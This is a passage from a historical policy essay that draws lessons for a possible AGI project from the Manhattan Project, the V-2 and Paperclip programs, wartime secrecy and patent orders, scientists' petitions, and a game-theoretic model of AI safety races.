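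Later on-the-record statements cover less. In October 2026 the Huawei executive Richard Yu said that China was developing its own EUV equipment, according to the Russian-language report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). He gave no date and did not mention Shenzhen. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that the start-up Langdao Silex showed a light source and promised to bring it to market in three to five years. The source produced 15 watts, while ASML's production machines use hundreds, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Experts told Jo that China was unlikely to have a viable machine within a decade. They suspected that the announcements were meant partly to weaken export controls and attract funding.

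The Shenzhen account resembles the Soviet project in several ways. Its workers use false names and take apart a rival's product, and the bottleneck is again something that drawings cannot supply, precision mirrors from the German company Zeiss. But Kurchatov needed only one explosion, whatever it cost, while a chip machine has to print wafers every day at a price a factory can afford. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. China already produces an older type of lithography machine, which uses longer-wavelength light, but James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts output at five a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

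## Finding and keeping the people

The Manhattan Project could get equipment through priority ratings, but the ratings did not cover nuclear physicists. By late 1942 many of the best in the United States already had war work, especially at MIT's radar laboratory, and Oppenheimer had to persuade them to leave it for a bomb that might not work. He spent the first three months of 1943 traveling between universities to find staff for Los Alamos. In January, according to the Nuclear Museum, he told Conant that only one of the men he had approached had agreed to come. That was Robert Bacher, a Cornell physicist then at the radar laboratory.

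The chance to beat Germany to the bomb was a strong argument for joining Los Alamos, but the war also gave people reasons to refuse. Isidor Rabi, a senior physicist at the radar laboratory, turned down the post of associate director at Los Alamos because he thought the Allies could lose the war for lack of radar. He helped only as a consultant.

### The fight over uniforms

Groves wanted the senior scientists to be Army officers, and Oppenheimer liked the idea. He had started to enroll as a lieutenant colonel and taken the physical examination, as Thorpe and Shapin recount in *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (2000). Rabi and Bacher, who knew the military from their radar work, threatened to stay out of the project on those terms. They argued that scientists could not freely criticize a superior officer's physics, and that the Army could give the whole laboratory orders on any question. Oppenheimer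 warned Conant that if the laboratory stayed military, the MIT physicists would not come and many others would back out.

Groves and Conant partly gave way. In a letter of 25 February 1943, which Oppenheimer could show to recruits, they agreed that the laboratory would be civilian during its research stage, under a contract with the University of California. Once the work turned to large, dangerous experiments, no earlier than January 1944, commissioned officers would make up the scientific staff. Until then, staff would get the same draft deferment as scientists on OSRD contracts. Nobody hired as a civilian would have to accept a commission. Bacher's letter of acceptance included his resignation, effective on the day the Army militarized the laboratory.

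The Army never made the scientists officers, even after the laboratory moved on to the kind of work the letter described. Rabi and Bacher could bargain because they had other important work to go back to, and because their colleagues were likely to follow them. After the war Groves blamed many of the laboratory's troubles on Rabi's stand.

### The colloquium

Groves also lost people because of his limits on information. He had insisted that Oppenheimer take an experienced industrial physicist, Edward Condon of Westinghouse, as his deputy. Condon resigned in April 1943, citing the security rules. A few weeks later Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division, proposed a weekly colloquium. At the first one Oppenheimer reviewed the entire program, and Groves told him this was disturbing. They compromised by admitting only people with a science degree whom colleagues had vouched for, and by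 restricting talk about the project's other sites.

Groves accepted the colloquium for the sake of morale. It was a small concession, since it took up a few hours a week and the fence around Los Alamos limited where the information could go. The physicist Victor Weisskopf saw a similar benefit in one of Oppenheimer's committees. It made people feel they knew what was going on, and he considered that feeling valuable even if it was an illusion.

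Most of the testimony that Thorpe and Shapin collected comes from physicists, often speaking many years later. Rabi wrote to Weisskopf that not everybody had shared their mood of exaltation. No one can say how many people would have left without the colloquium, but Condon's resignation shows that losing people was a real risk.

### Pay and the draft

Scientists also negotiated over money. According to the Manhattan District's history of staffing at sites other than Los Alamos, the staff of research contractors, mostly universities, probably got the largest raises on the project. The raises compensated them for the academic privileges they had given up and brought their pay closer to that of scientists in industry. Officials thought many of the demands were excessive but met them because the project could not succeed without these people. Salaries above $9,000 a year needed approval from Groves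 and the under secretary of war.

Draft deferments covered senior scientists, but the Army was calling up younger technicians whom the project needed. In May 1943 the Army created the Special Engineer Detachment, which assigned technical workers back to the project after their induction. According to the Nuclear Museum, the detachment grew from 334 men to 1,823 by 1945. Thorpe and Shapin estimate that its members made up about half of the Los Alamos laboratory's 2,200 workers in May 1945. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Scientists in uniform* gives a lower share, 42 percent, for all uniformed staff, perhaps at a different date.

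These soldiers could not resign, and they got less than the physicists did. Only about 29 percent had college degrees, so the compromise over the colloquium shut most of them out. Their civilian bosses won them some relief. George Kistiakowsky, who ran the explosives work, blocked Groves's plan to put junior officers in charge of them at the test sites, and a new commander dropped morning reveille and calisthenics.

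Ordinary workers came under a third system. The federal employment service had to send suitable applicants to the project before offering them other jobs. In principle, anyone who quit without a certificate from their employer could not take a new job for sixty days. Electricians came on ninety-day loans from their regular employers, an early use of the fixed terms that DARPA later used routinely. Judging by the turnover at Hanford, the rules were better at recruiting workers than at keeping them.

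### What ended with the war

The end of the war in August 1945 removed the reason for staying. Thorpe and Shapin write that many scientists returned to their universities with relief, though they also remembered never having had so much fun. Oppenheimer left in October. Some enlisted specialists arranged their discharge and immediately started work as civilian employees, according to a post on Ralph's personal blog (2011). Many others went back to school, including Val Fitch, who later won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

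Several of the project's methods for recruiting and keeping people depended on the war. Draft deferment matters only to people who might otherwise have to fight, and Groves could not have staffed half a laboratory with soldiers if the Army had not been drafting engineers. The government also capped wage increases across American industry, so private companies could not outbid the project. A peacetime AGI project would have no such cap to protect it from the companies that now compete for AI researchers. Good colleagues, hard problems and some independence also attract scientists in peacetime, but universities could offer all of these in 1945, and they got many of their physicists back.

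### The refugees

Many of the colleagues who made Los Alamos attractive were refugees. In 1933 Hitler's government dismissed Jewish civil servants, including professors, and Bethe lost his post at Tübingen. Enrico Fermi left Italy in 1938, when new racial laws threatened his Jewish wife. The United States had not planned to recruit them for a weapon, and Germany had driven many of them out before anyone knew that uranium could fission.

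Physicists' contributions are hard to measure because much of their research was secret and never reached the patent office, as the economist Petra Moser explains in *Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says* (2014). *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) studies chemists instead, using patents from 1920 to 1970. It compares patenting by American inventors before and after 1933 in the research fields of German Jewish chemists who came to the United States and in the fields of other German chemists. Anything that affected American chemistry as a whole, such as the Depression or the war, should have affected both sets of fields, so a gap that opened after 1933 is evidence of the émigrés' effect.

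American patenting rose 31 percent in the émigrés' fields by this comparison, and according to NBER it stayed high into the 1950s. The comparison would mislead if the émigrés had moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. To check, Moser and her colleagues used the pre-1933 fields of dismissed chemists to predict where the émigrés would have an effect. Nazi officials dismissed people for their ancestry or politics, which had nothing to do with their fields' prospects in America. This method also showed a substantial increase.

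Records of more than 500,000 inventors suggest that the increase came mainly from new researchers whom the émigrés drew into their fields, since people already working there did not become much more productive. As with OSRD's clusters, part of the increase probably reflects people who moved from elsewhere, so the gain to the country was probably smaller than 31 percent. The increase also took decades, so it is weak evidence of what a project on a deadline could expect from hiring foreign experts.

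### The V-2 and its workforce

Germany kept its rocket engineers. The German army had built a research center for them at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast, with Wernher von Braun as technical director. Their main task was the long-range missile later called the V-2. In *Engineering Consent*, Petersen (2005) finds that they worked so hard for the regime and went along with its crimes because of a mixture of professional ambition, pressure from the military, fear, and the internal life of the base.

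The V-2 was a technical success but a very poor weapon. The historian Michael Neufeld estimates that the program cost roughly half a billion wartime dollars, about a quarter of the Manhattan Project's cost, in a much smaller economy. German crews fired about 3,000 V-2s, each carrying about a ton of explosive, which together was less than Allied bombers could drop in a single heavy raid. Weapons and Warfare cites the historian Dieter Hölsken's view that the missile came too early, because the electronics of the time could not guide it well enough to justify the expense.

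The managers turned to concentration camp prisoners for production. In April 1943 Arthur Rudolph, Peenemünde's chief production engineer, visited an aircraft plant that used prisoners from Sachsenhausen and enthusiastically adopted the method, according to the White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Von Braun, the V-2, and Slave Labor* (2020). In 1985 Rudolph claimed he had learned "to my horror" of the plan to use slave labor in the later underground factory.

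After a British air raid on Peenemünde in August 1943, the Nazi leadership and the missile staff moved production to that factory, in tunnels near Nordhausen in central Germany. The SS set up a camp there called Dora, later Mittelbau. Over 10,000 prisoners spent more than six months digging out the tunnels, and by 1944 Dora held over 60,000, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Slave Labor*. About 20,000 prisoners died in the camp and its branches. More than twice as many people died building the factory and the missiles as died in V-2 attacks, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Wonder Weapons and Slave Labor* (2020).

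The SS got the tunnels dug by force, but this depended on a supply of prisoners it was willing to work to death. The design work still needed engineers who wanted to do it, and after the war the United States and the Soviet Union both went looking for them.

### Paperclip and the night of the trains

Operation Paperclip brought about 1,600 German and Austrian specialists to the United States. Some came willingly. The Deutschlandmuseum's *Operation Ossawakim* notes that the Western powers pressed others, for example by detaining them first. President Truman's policy excluded anyone who had been more than a nominal member of the Nazi Party, which threatened to keep out people the military wanted most, such as von Braun, who had been an SS officer. In 1985 the journalist Linda Hunt reported that the officials running Paperclip had arranged for damaging security reports to be rewritten. A 1947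 report on von Braun called him a potential security threat, and a revised version the next year dropped that judgment.

The Soviet Union first employed its German specialists in the occupied zone, where they restored V-2 production. On 13 May 1946 Stalin signed a secret order to move all the missile work and the German experts to Russia by the end of the year. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*, Ivan Serov, the head of the Soviet secret police in Germany, planned to use 2,500 security officers and give the Germans no warning, so that they could not run away. In the early hours of 22 October, soldiers put about 2,300 specialists and their families on trains. The foreword to Albring's *Gorodomlya Island*, a memoir by one of the Germans, gives the total as close to 7,000 people on 92 trains.

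RussianSpaceWeb counts 177 rocket specialists among them. The main Soviet missile institute, NII-88, employed 136 people from the group and sent 73 to Gorodomlya, an island in a lake northwest of Moscow. Seven weeks before the trains left, the armaments ministry had ordered the institute's branch on the island to be set up, so that it could employ Germans while keeping them away from its main missile work. The arrangement resembled the sharashkas, except that the Germans had not been convicted of anything. After about five years the armaments minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in a letter that the Germans had become less effective because of their "long isolation from modern science and technology", and the government then let them go home. Sandboxx's *The Soviet version of Operation Paperclip was way bigger (but less successful)* quotes the letter.

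The United States also kept von Braun's group under close control at first, on an Army base in Texas, but later gave them citizenship, security clearances and large projects. Von Braun led the center that developed the Saturn V, and Rudolph managed the rocket's program. In 1984, after the Justice Department investigated his part in the use of slave labor, Rudolph agreed to give up his citizenship and moved to Germany. Von Braun had died in 1977 without facing any official consequences.

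The Soviet Union benefited quickly from its German rocket specialists, but the benefits then stopped. The Germans helped Soviet engineers learn to build the V-2, and the Soviets flew a Russian-made copy in 1948. That was most of what Moscow needed for a catch-up project. Locking the Germans away evidently did not cripple the program, since Soviet engineers launched the first satellite in 1957, ahead of the Americans. But the Soviet Union gave up whatever the Germans might have designed next, while the United States was still getting new work from its own German group more than twenty years after the war.

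### Qian Xuesen

The United States drove away Qian Xuesen, an expert it already had. Qian came from China in 1935 and became a leading aeronautical engineer at the California Institute of Technology. During the war he worked on rockets for the American military. In 1949 he took up a professorship at Caltech and applied for American citizenship, according to Seton Hall University.

In 1950 the FBI accused Qian Xuesen of having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, when he was friendly with students who supported it. He denied it, but the government revoked his security clearance, which shut him out of much of his field. When he prepared to leave for China, officials detained him near Los Angeles for more than ten days. For the next five years the government had an order to deport him but would not let him leave. Qi writes in *Qian Xuesen* that he left in 1955 in exchange for American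 pilots captured in the Korean War. Qian said he had no reason to come back. Dan Kimball, a former Navy secretary, later called forcing him out "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

Suspicion of Qian lasted long after he left. In 1998 a US defense intelligence briefing listed his departure as a transfer of secrets about the Titan missile, on which he had supposedly worked. *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret* (Aftergood, 2008) points out that the government signed the first Titan contract in October 1955, a month after Qian left the country.

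Qian led China's missile development, including the early Dongfeng missiles. His contribution is hard to separate from Soviet help, because in the late 1950s the Soviet Union supplied China with missiles to copy, which were descended from the V-2. But Qian stayed in China after the Soviet advisers left in 1960.

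## Secrecy, and scientists' attempts to decide how the bomb was used

Robert Oppenheimer had closer left-wing ties than those over which Qian Xuesen lost his security clearance, but Groves needed him. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party and listed replacing him as one option. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance in July "irrespective of the information which you have". Groves later wrote that speed came before everything else, including security.

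Vannevar Bush had reasoned in a similar way in February 1942, when the Navy refused to clear the physicist Arthur Compton because he had signed some political petitions. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, a companion to his history of American nuclear secrecy, reproduces Bush's reply. Bush overrode the Navy, treating secrecy as a way to control people as well as documents. He argued that a scientist who already knew the subject was safer inside the project, under oath and observation, than outside it. He added that if a bomb was close, it might be wise to bring in practically every American physicist who knew the field.

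### How compartmentalization worked

Physicists began the secrecy themselves. In April 1940 a committee of the National Research Council persuaded most American scientists to hold back papers on uranium fission. Bush's agencies then adopted compartmentalization, giving each worker only the information needed for their own task, and applied it mainly to research groups. The Army extended it to almost everything. Officials divided plant blueprints so that no one person could infer what the plant was for. They told manufacturers not to build and assemble an item in the same place, and told plant managers to spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers. The project also used code names, such as "94" for plutonium and "A. H. Comas" for Compton.

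Guards checked passes at the gate, and at Los Alamos badge colors showed how much each person was allowed to know. Security agents worked undercover as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers. Censors read about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium, plutonium and a list of other materials. Groves had feared that the request would do more harm than good by telling thousands of journalists what to look for. Censors let newspapers near Hanford report on the Army's land purchases, because silence about something residents could see would have drawn more attention.

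Groves claimed that compartmentalization also made people work better, by making them "stick to their knitting". This was plausible in the production plants. The operators at Y-12, many of them young women just out of high school, adjusted machines that enriched uranium without knowing what the machines made. Officials gave them a believable but false explanation. Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, recalled that these operators beat Berkeley's physicists in a production race because the physicists kept stopping to investigate small movements of the dials.

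The policy hampered researchers more. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other. The rules allowed only named people to exchange information, required that it help both laboratories, and excluded production reactors, weapons and schedules. Groves's own scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, thought the rules might prove too strict. The weekly colloquium at Los Alamos remained the main exception.

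Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. He said nobody had realized that factories could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb, because the people who knew each half of the argument did not share what they knew. His figure is a guess by a determined opponent of the policy, and the delay he described probably dates from 1940 and 1941, before Groves took over. James Franck, a Nobel laureate at Chicago, was more sympathetic, saying in September 1945 that the officers had to be unrelenting, but that their policy had exacted a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

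### Whom the secrecy kept out

Project leaders wanted secrecy to keep Germany from speeding up its own work or sabotaging theirs, and to surprise the enemy with the finished weapon. Groves later said that he had also aimed from the start to keep the secrets from the Soviet Union, and in practice from every other country. British officials who arrived in late 1942 found that the Americans used compartmentalization as an excuse to withhold information from them, and the two governments took months to settle the dispute.

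Congress was a particular worry because, as Wellerstein points out, its members could have cut the project's funding or forced a public debate, whereas the Germans probably could not have stopped it even if they had known about it. Once the expected budget for fiscal 1945 reached $600 million, Roosevelt had Stimson, Bush and General Marshall brief seven congressional leaders, three from the House in February 1944 and four senators in June. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel threatened to fight the budget in public unless someone told him what it was for. He had heard that a barrel of the new material "would destroy Berlin and keep it burning for a year". Stimson and one of Engel's House colleagues persuaded him to drop his objections in return for a visit, and in May he toured Oak Ridge with four other members, more than two years after construction began.

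### What the secrecy achieved

Security staff investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most resulted from carelessness. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the idea to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

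Investigators found no Axis espionage against the project. This is weaker evidence that the secrecy system worked than it looks, because Germany had decided against a full bomb program in June 1942, the month the Army began to take over the American one. Secrecy may still have helped by giving German leaders no reason to reconsider.

The system mostly failed against the Soviet Union. Agents caught Soviet informants at Berkeley in 1943 and at Chicago in 1944, and the laboratories dismissed them. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that the project's internal historians then wrote that prompt action had stopped any substantial loss of information. The historians did not know that Klaus Fuchs and an Army sergeant, David Greenglass, had been spying at Los Alamos. The need-to-know rule could not stop Fuchs, because he needed much of what he passed on to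 do his job. An AGI project would have the same problem with any researcher who needed access to the model weights.

Secrecy could also draw attention to the project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this pointed to a secret program. In June 1945 the military kept American and British atomic scientists away from a meeting in Moscow. The chemist Irving Langmuir thought this should have tipped off the Russians, but TIME, which reported his remark, doubted that they had drawn that conclusion.

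### Secrecy orders on patents

The bomb project is a poor case for measuring the harm done by secrecy, since nobody can observe the same project without it. Ordinary patents allow a better test. In July 1940 Congress authorized the Patent Office to order an invention kept secret and suspend its patent application. The office issued an order if any one of four government agencies recommended it, and the inventor could not appeal. Disclosure could bring two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 orders, on roughly one in 25 applications, in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945.

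*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) uses that mass release to study later invention. Reviewers chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so a direct comparison of secret and open patents would mislead. Gross therefore compared secret applications with open ones of the same type and year, then tested whether the gap differed between early and late filings. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 was secret for only a few months. If the reviewers' standards stayed the same, the difference between the early and late gaps reflects the length of secrecy.

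Among firms without research contracts from Bush's agency, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. Most of the loss in citations came in the first few years. Citations from later patents differ little, so Gross describes the loss as a missing generation of follow-on inventions. New chemical terms from secret patents were also almost absent from DuPont's product catalogs in 1944 and 1946, but not in 1949.

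Firms that received many secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was concentrated in small firms and in firms without government research contracts. Firms that stopped patenting might have kept their inventions as trade secrets instead. Gross thinks it more likely that they did less research, because large firms usually turn to trade secrets, and they reacted less.

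The secrecy orders kept technology out of print. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents spread into other patents and into books only from 1945. But other wartime controls ended at about the same time, so the delay may not be due to the orders alone. A word's absence from books also does not show that the technology was kept from spies. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret after the general release, so his results apply to the commercial fringe of secret work and not to the bomb.

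### The race with Germany

Scientists accepted secrecy largely because they believed they were racing Hitler. German chemists had discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, and many of the refugees among them knew from experience how good German physics was. According to Houghton's University of Maryland dissertation, American officials thought the German project was well ahead of theirs. But German officials had concluded in 1942 that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and would use materials and workers they needed elsewhere.

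Haydn Belfield, in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that the mistaken belief in a race with Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, and he warns that AI experts could make the same mistake about China. The decade is speculative, but his advice to find out whether the rival is racing is easier to defend, because the Allies did eventually find out. In 1944, intelligence teams following the armies into Europe established that Germany was not close to having a bomb. By then the project had three large plants under construction or in operation and a second enemy, Japan, to use the bomb against, and its leaders did not slow down.

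One scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, left the project over its purpose. He had joined to deter Hitler and had doubts well before he resigned, but he kept working because, as he says in *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay on leaving, he describes a "disagreeable shock" in March 1944, when he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he resigned and sailed home before Christmas.

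Security officers showed Rotblat's superior, James Chadwick, a thick dossier that made Rotblat out to be a Soviet spy. They also forbade Rotblat to tell colleagues why he was leaving, according to *Rotblat* (2009). His departure therefore could not start an argument at Los Alamos. Rotblat wrote later that those who stayed mostly wanted to see whether the bomb would work, or thought it would save American lives.

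### The panel and the Franck Report

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was the first to try to influence policy. In 1944 he met both Churchill and Roosevelt and argued that secrecy would lead to an arms race, which only an open exchange of information among nations could prevent. Neither agreed, and in September they ordered inquiries to make sure that Bohr was not leaking information to the Russians.

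In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise President Truman on atomic policy. Its members included Bush, Conant and James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. A scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence advised it. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Its members had discussed a harmless demonstration only briefly, over lunch the day before.

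Scientists at Compton's Chicago laboratory had finished most of their work by then and had time to discuss what would follow. A committee of seven under Franck, including Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, completed a report on 11 June. They argued that the United States could not keep a monopoly, because the basic physics was known everywhere and other countries would have bombs within a few years. Safety would therefore depend on an international agreement, and a country that had used such a weapon without warning would struggle to win trust. They proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations.

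When Franck agreed to join the project, he obtained a promise that he could put his views to senior officials before the bomb was used. He took the Franck Report to Washington, but Stimson's office said Stimson was away. Compton left the report with a covering note in which he objected that it ignored the lives the bomb might save. Stimson's aide referred the question to the scientific panel. On 16 June its four members wrote, "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They feared that a demonstration would not end the war, and they claimed no special competence in political or military questions. Oppenheimer later said that they "didn't know beans" about the military situation in Japan.

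### The petition and the poll

Szilard then wrote a petition to Truman. The 3 July version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, said the signers had feared an atomic attack on the United States, and asked Truman not to use the bomb at that stage of the war. Szilard softened it to get more signatures. *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated 17 July, the day after the New Mexico test, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the detailed surrender terms and still refused to surrender. Szilard and 69 others at Chicago signed this version.

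At Los Alamos, Edward Teller declined to help with Szilard's petition. He wrote to Szilard that it was not his place to object to how the military used the weapon, and that using it in combat might be the best way to convince people that the next war would be fatal. He sent a copy of the letter to Oppenheimer, who opposed circulating the petition there. Groves meanwhile looked for a reason to act against Szilard. On 4 July he wrote to Churchill's science adviser to ask about one of Szilard's meetings (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*).

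Szilard sent the final version of his petition through Compton, who gave it to Nichols, who gave it to Groves. Groves held it until August. The Army had already ordered its air force on 25 July to drop the first bomb as soon as weather allowed after about 3 August. Stimson's assistant filed the petition as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. The Nuclear Museum says both men were still in Europe, but Wellerstein reproduces notes of a meeting in Stimson's office on 2 August, where Stimson argued about publishing the Smyth Report, so his absence does not explain why he never read the petition.

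Compton also had the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, poll the Chicago scientists on 12 July. Each of the 150 who answered chose one of five courses of action.

| Course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bombs in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese witnesses, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
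| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

Mitchell reports in *The First Nuclear Protest* that over 80 percent favored a demonstration. The three middle rows add up to 83 percent, but a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an attack on a military target. On that reading, 61 percent accepted some military use. Officials who wanted to proceed and scientists who wanted to stop them could therefore both cite the poll in their support.

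### Why the campaign for civilian control did better

Lateness partly explains these failures. The Franck Report arrived ten days after the recommendation it opposed, and the petition reached Groves as the order to attack was going out. Limited access also contributed, since every document passed through someone who disagreed with it. But Bohr failed too, though he had acted early and met both Roosevelt and Churchill.

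Soon after the war, scientists campaigned successfully for civilian control of atomic energy. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have let serving military officers hold the top posts in a new atomic energy commission and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Groups of scientists from the project's sites formed what became the Federation of American Scientists. They lobbied Congress, briefed reporters and spoke to churches and civic groups. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, and Truman supported it. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 gave control to five civilian commissioners.

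Scientists were divided in this fight too, with Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence at first supporting May–Johnson, so disagreement among experts cannot be the main reason for the earlier defeat. More important, the Smyth Report had made the subject public. Scientists could now recruit allies who had never worked on the project, and Congress had to hold hearings and vote. Staff of AI companies who sign open letters use the same freedom to speak. The scientists were also asking for less. In 1945 they had wanted Truman to delay using a weapon that his advisers expected to save American lives, whereas civilian control kept the bomb under the president and did not require him to give up anything. Because openness and the size of the request changed together, we cannot tell from this comparison how much each mattered.

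The victory was partial, because after newspapers reported a Soviet spy ring in Canada in February 1946, senators gave the military a formal liaison committee and tightened the secrecy provisions. The act created a legal category, restricted data, that automatically covered information on weapons and fissionable material, whoever produced it. The scientists had also hoped for international control, but the Baruch Plan, which proposed it, failed at the United Nations.

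### The hydrogen bomb and its critics

The 1946 act also gave scientists a formal advisory role through the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet test, the eight members present unanimously advised against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Six of them thought it could become "a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never build it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi also condemned it, but wanted to invite other countries to join in renouncing it. The committee also opposed the effort because the existing design did not look workable.

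This time the scientists had early access and a united committee, but they still lost the argument. Teller, Lawrence, the military chiefs and McMahon pressed for the hydrogen bomb, and on 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue. Only a few officials and advisers took part in the debate. Sakharov later wrote that Soviet leaders would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, which suggests that following the committee's advice would not have stopped the Soviet program.

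In 1954 Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb counted against him. The Atomic Energy Commission had suspended his clearance the previous December, and a three-man board spent four weeks on charges about that opposition, his old Communist friends, and an incident from 1943. That year he had told security officers that someone was approaching scientists at Berkeley for the Soviet Union, but had refused to name the intermediary until Groves ordered him to. The intermediary was his friend Haakon Chevalier, a professor of French, who probably never passed on any secrets. Oppenheimer admitted at the hearing that much of what he had told the officers was a lie.

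The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission upheld the result by four votes to one, citing his character and associations, and said it did not object to his opinions. Groves, who had known most of the damaging facts in 1943, testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the rules of 1954. The country also no longer needed Oppenheimer as it had during the war. Other advisers could see from the hearing that they might be punished for unwelcome advice. The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022.

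Soviet designers had even less room to object. *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023) notes that the first generation was loyal to the state and suspicious of the West, and that dissidents such as Sakharov called for abolishing nuclear weapons only in the 1960s. After a hydrogen bomb test in November 1955, Sakharov proposed a toast to the hope that such bombs would never explode over cities. The marshal in charge answered with a crude joke, which Sakharov took to mean that scientists should make the weapon and leave its use to the leaders. In 1961 he urged Khrushchev not to resume testing, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of other officials. He had more success in 1962, when he pressed his minister to accept a test ban that exempted underground tests. The superpowers agreed to a ban of that kind a year later. In 1968 he published an essay abroad calling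 for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West, and the government removed him from secret work.

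## Safety under a deadline

Sakharov turned against nuclear tests after estimating how many people their fallout would harm. The people who ran the American, British and Soviet programs also had to judge risks that nobody had measured, usually under a deadline or in competition with a rival.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for AI as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

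A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins. Skill usually decides the race when µ is large, but teams can win by cutting corners when µ is small.

Armstrong and his colleagues look for the safety level at which no team gains by changing its own choice. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, that level is:

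s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Suppose one team cuts its safety level by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, and winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by about 0.005. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and the added risk of disaster in those cases lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so the team has no reason to change its safety level.

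The table applies their formulas to other cases.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity and fewer teams make these races safer, but more information makes them more dangerous. When all the teams know how far ahead the leader is, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, because the second team would then have to drop every precaution to draw level. The later paper *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result with a model in which teams may compete less if they learn they are far apart and take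 fewer precautions if they learn they are close.

The model assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, and it treats the race as a single choice. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead spreads development over many rounds and makes reckless teams bear the risk themselves. The model also assumes there is a rival, although the Manhattan Project's leaders were wrong about theirs. Finally, it assumes that safety always slows a team down and that a team knows how much risk it is taking. These last two assumptions matter most for the historical cases.

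Researchers also disagree about whether the size of a possible disaster would restrain anyone. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), if coming first brings a big enough advantage, players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the advantage may be smaller than racers think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

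### Would the bomb ignite the air?

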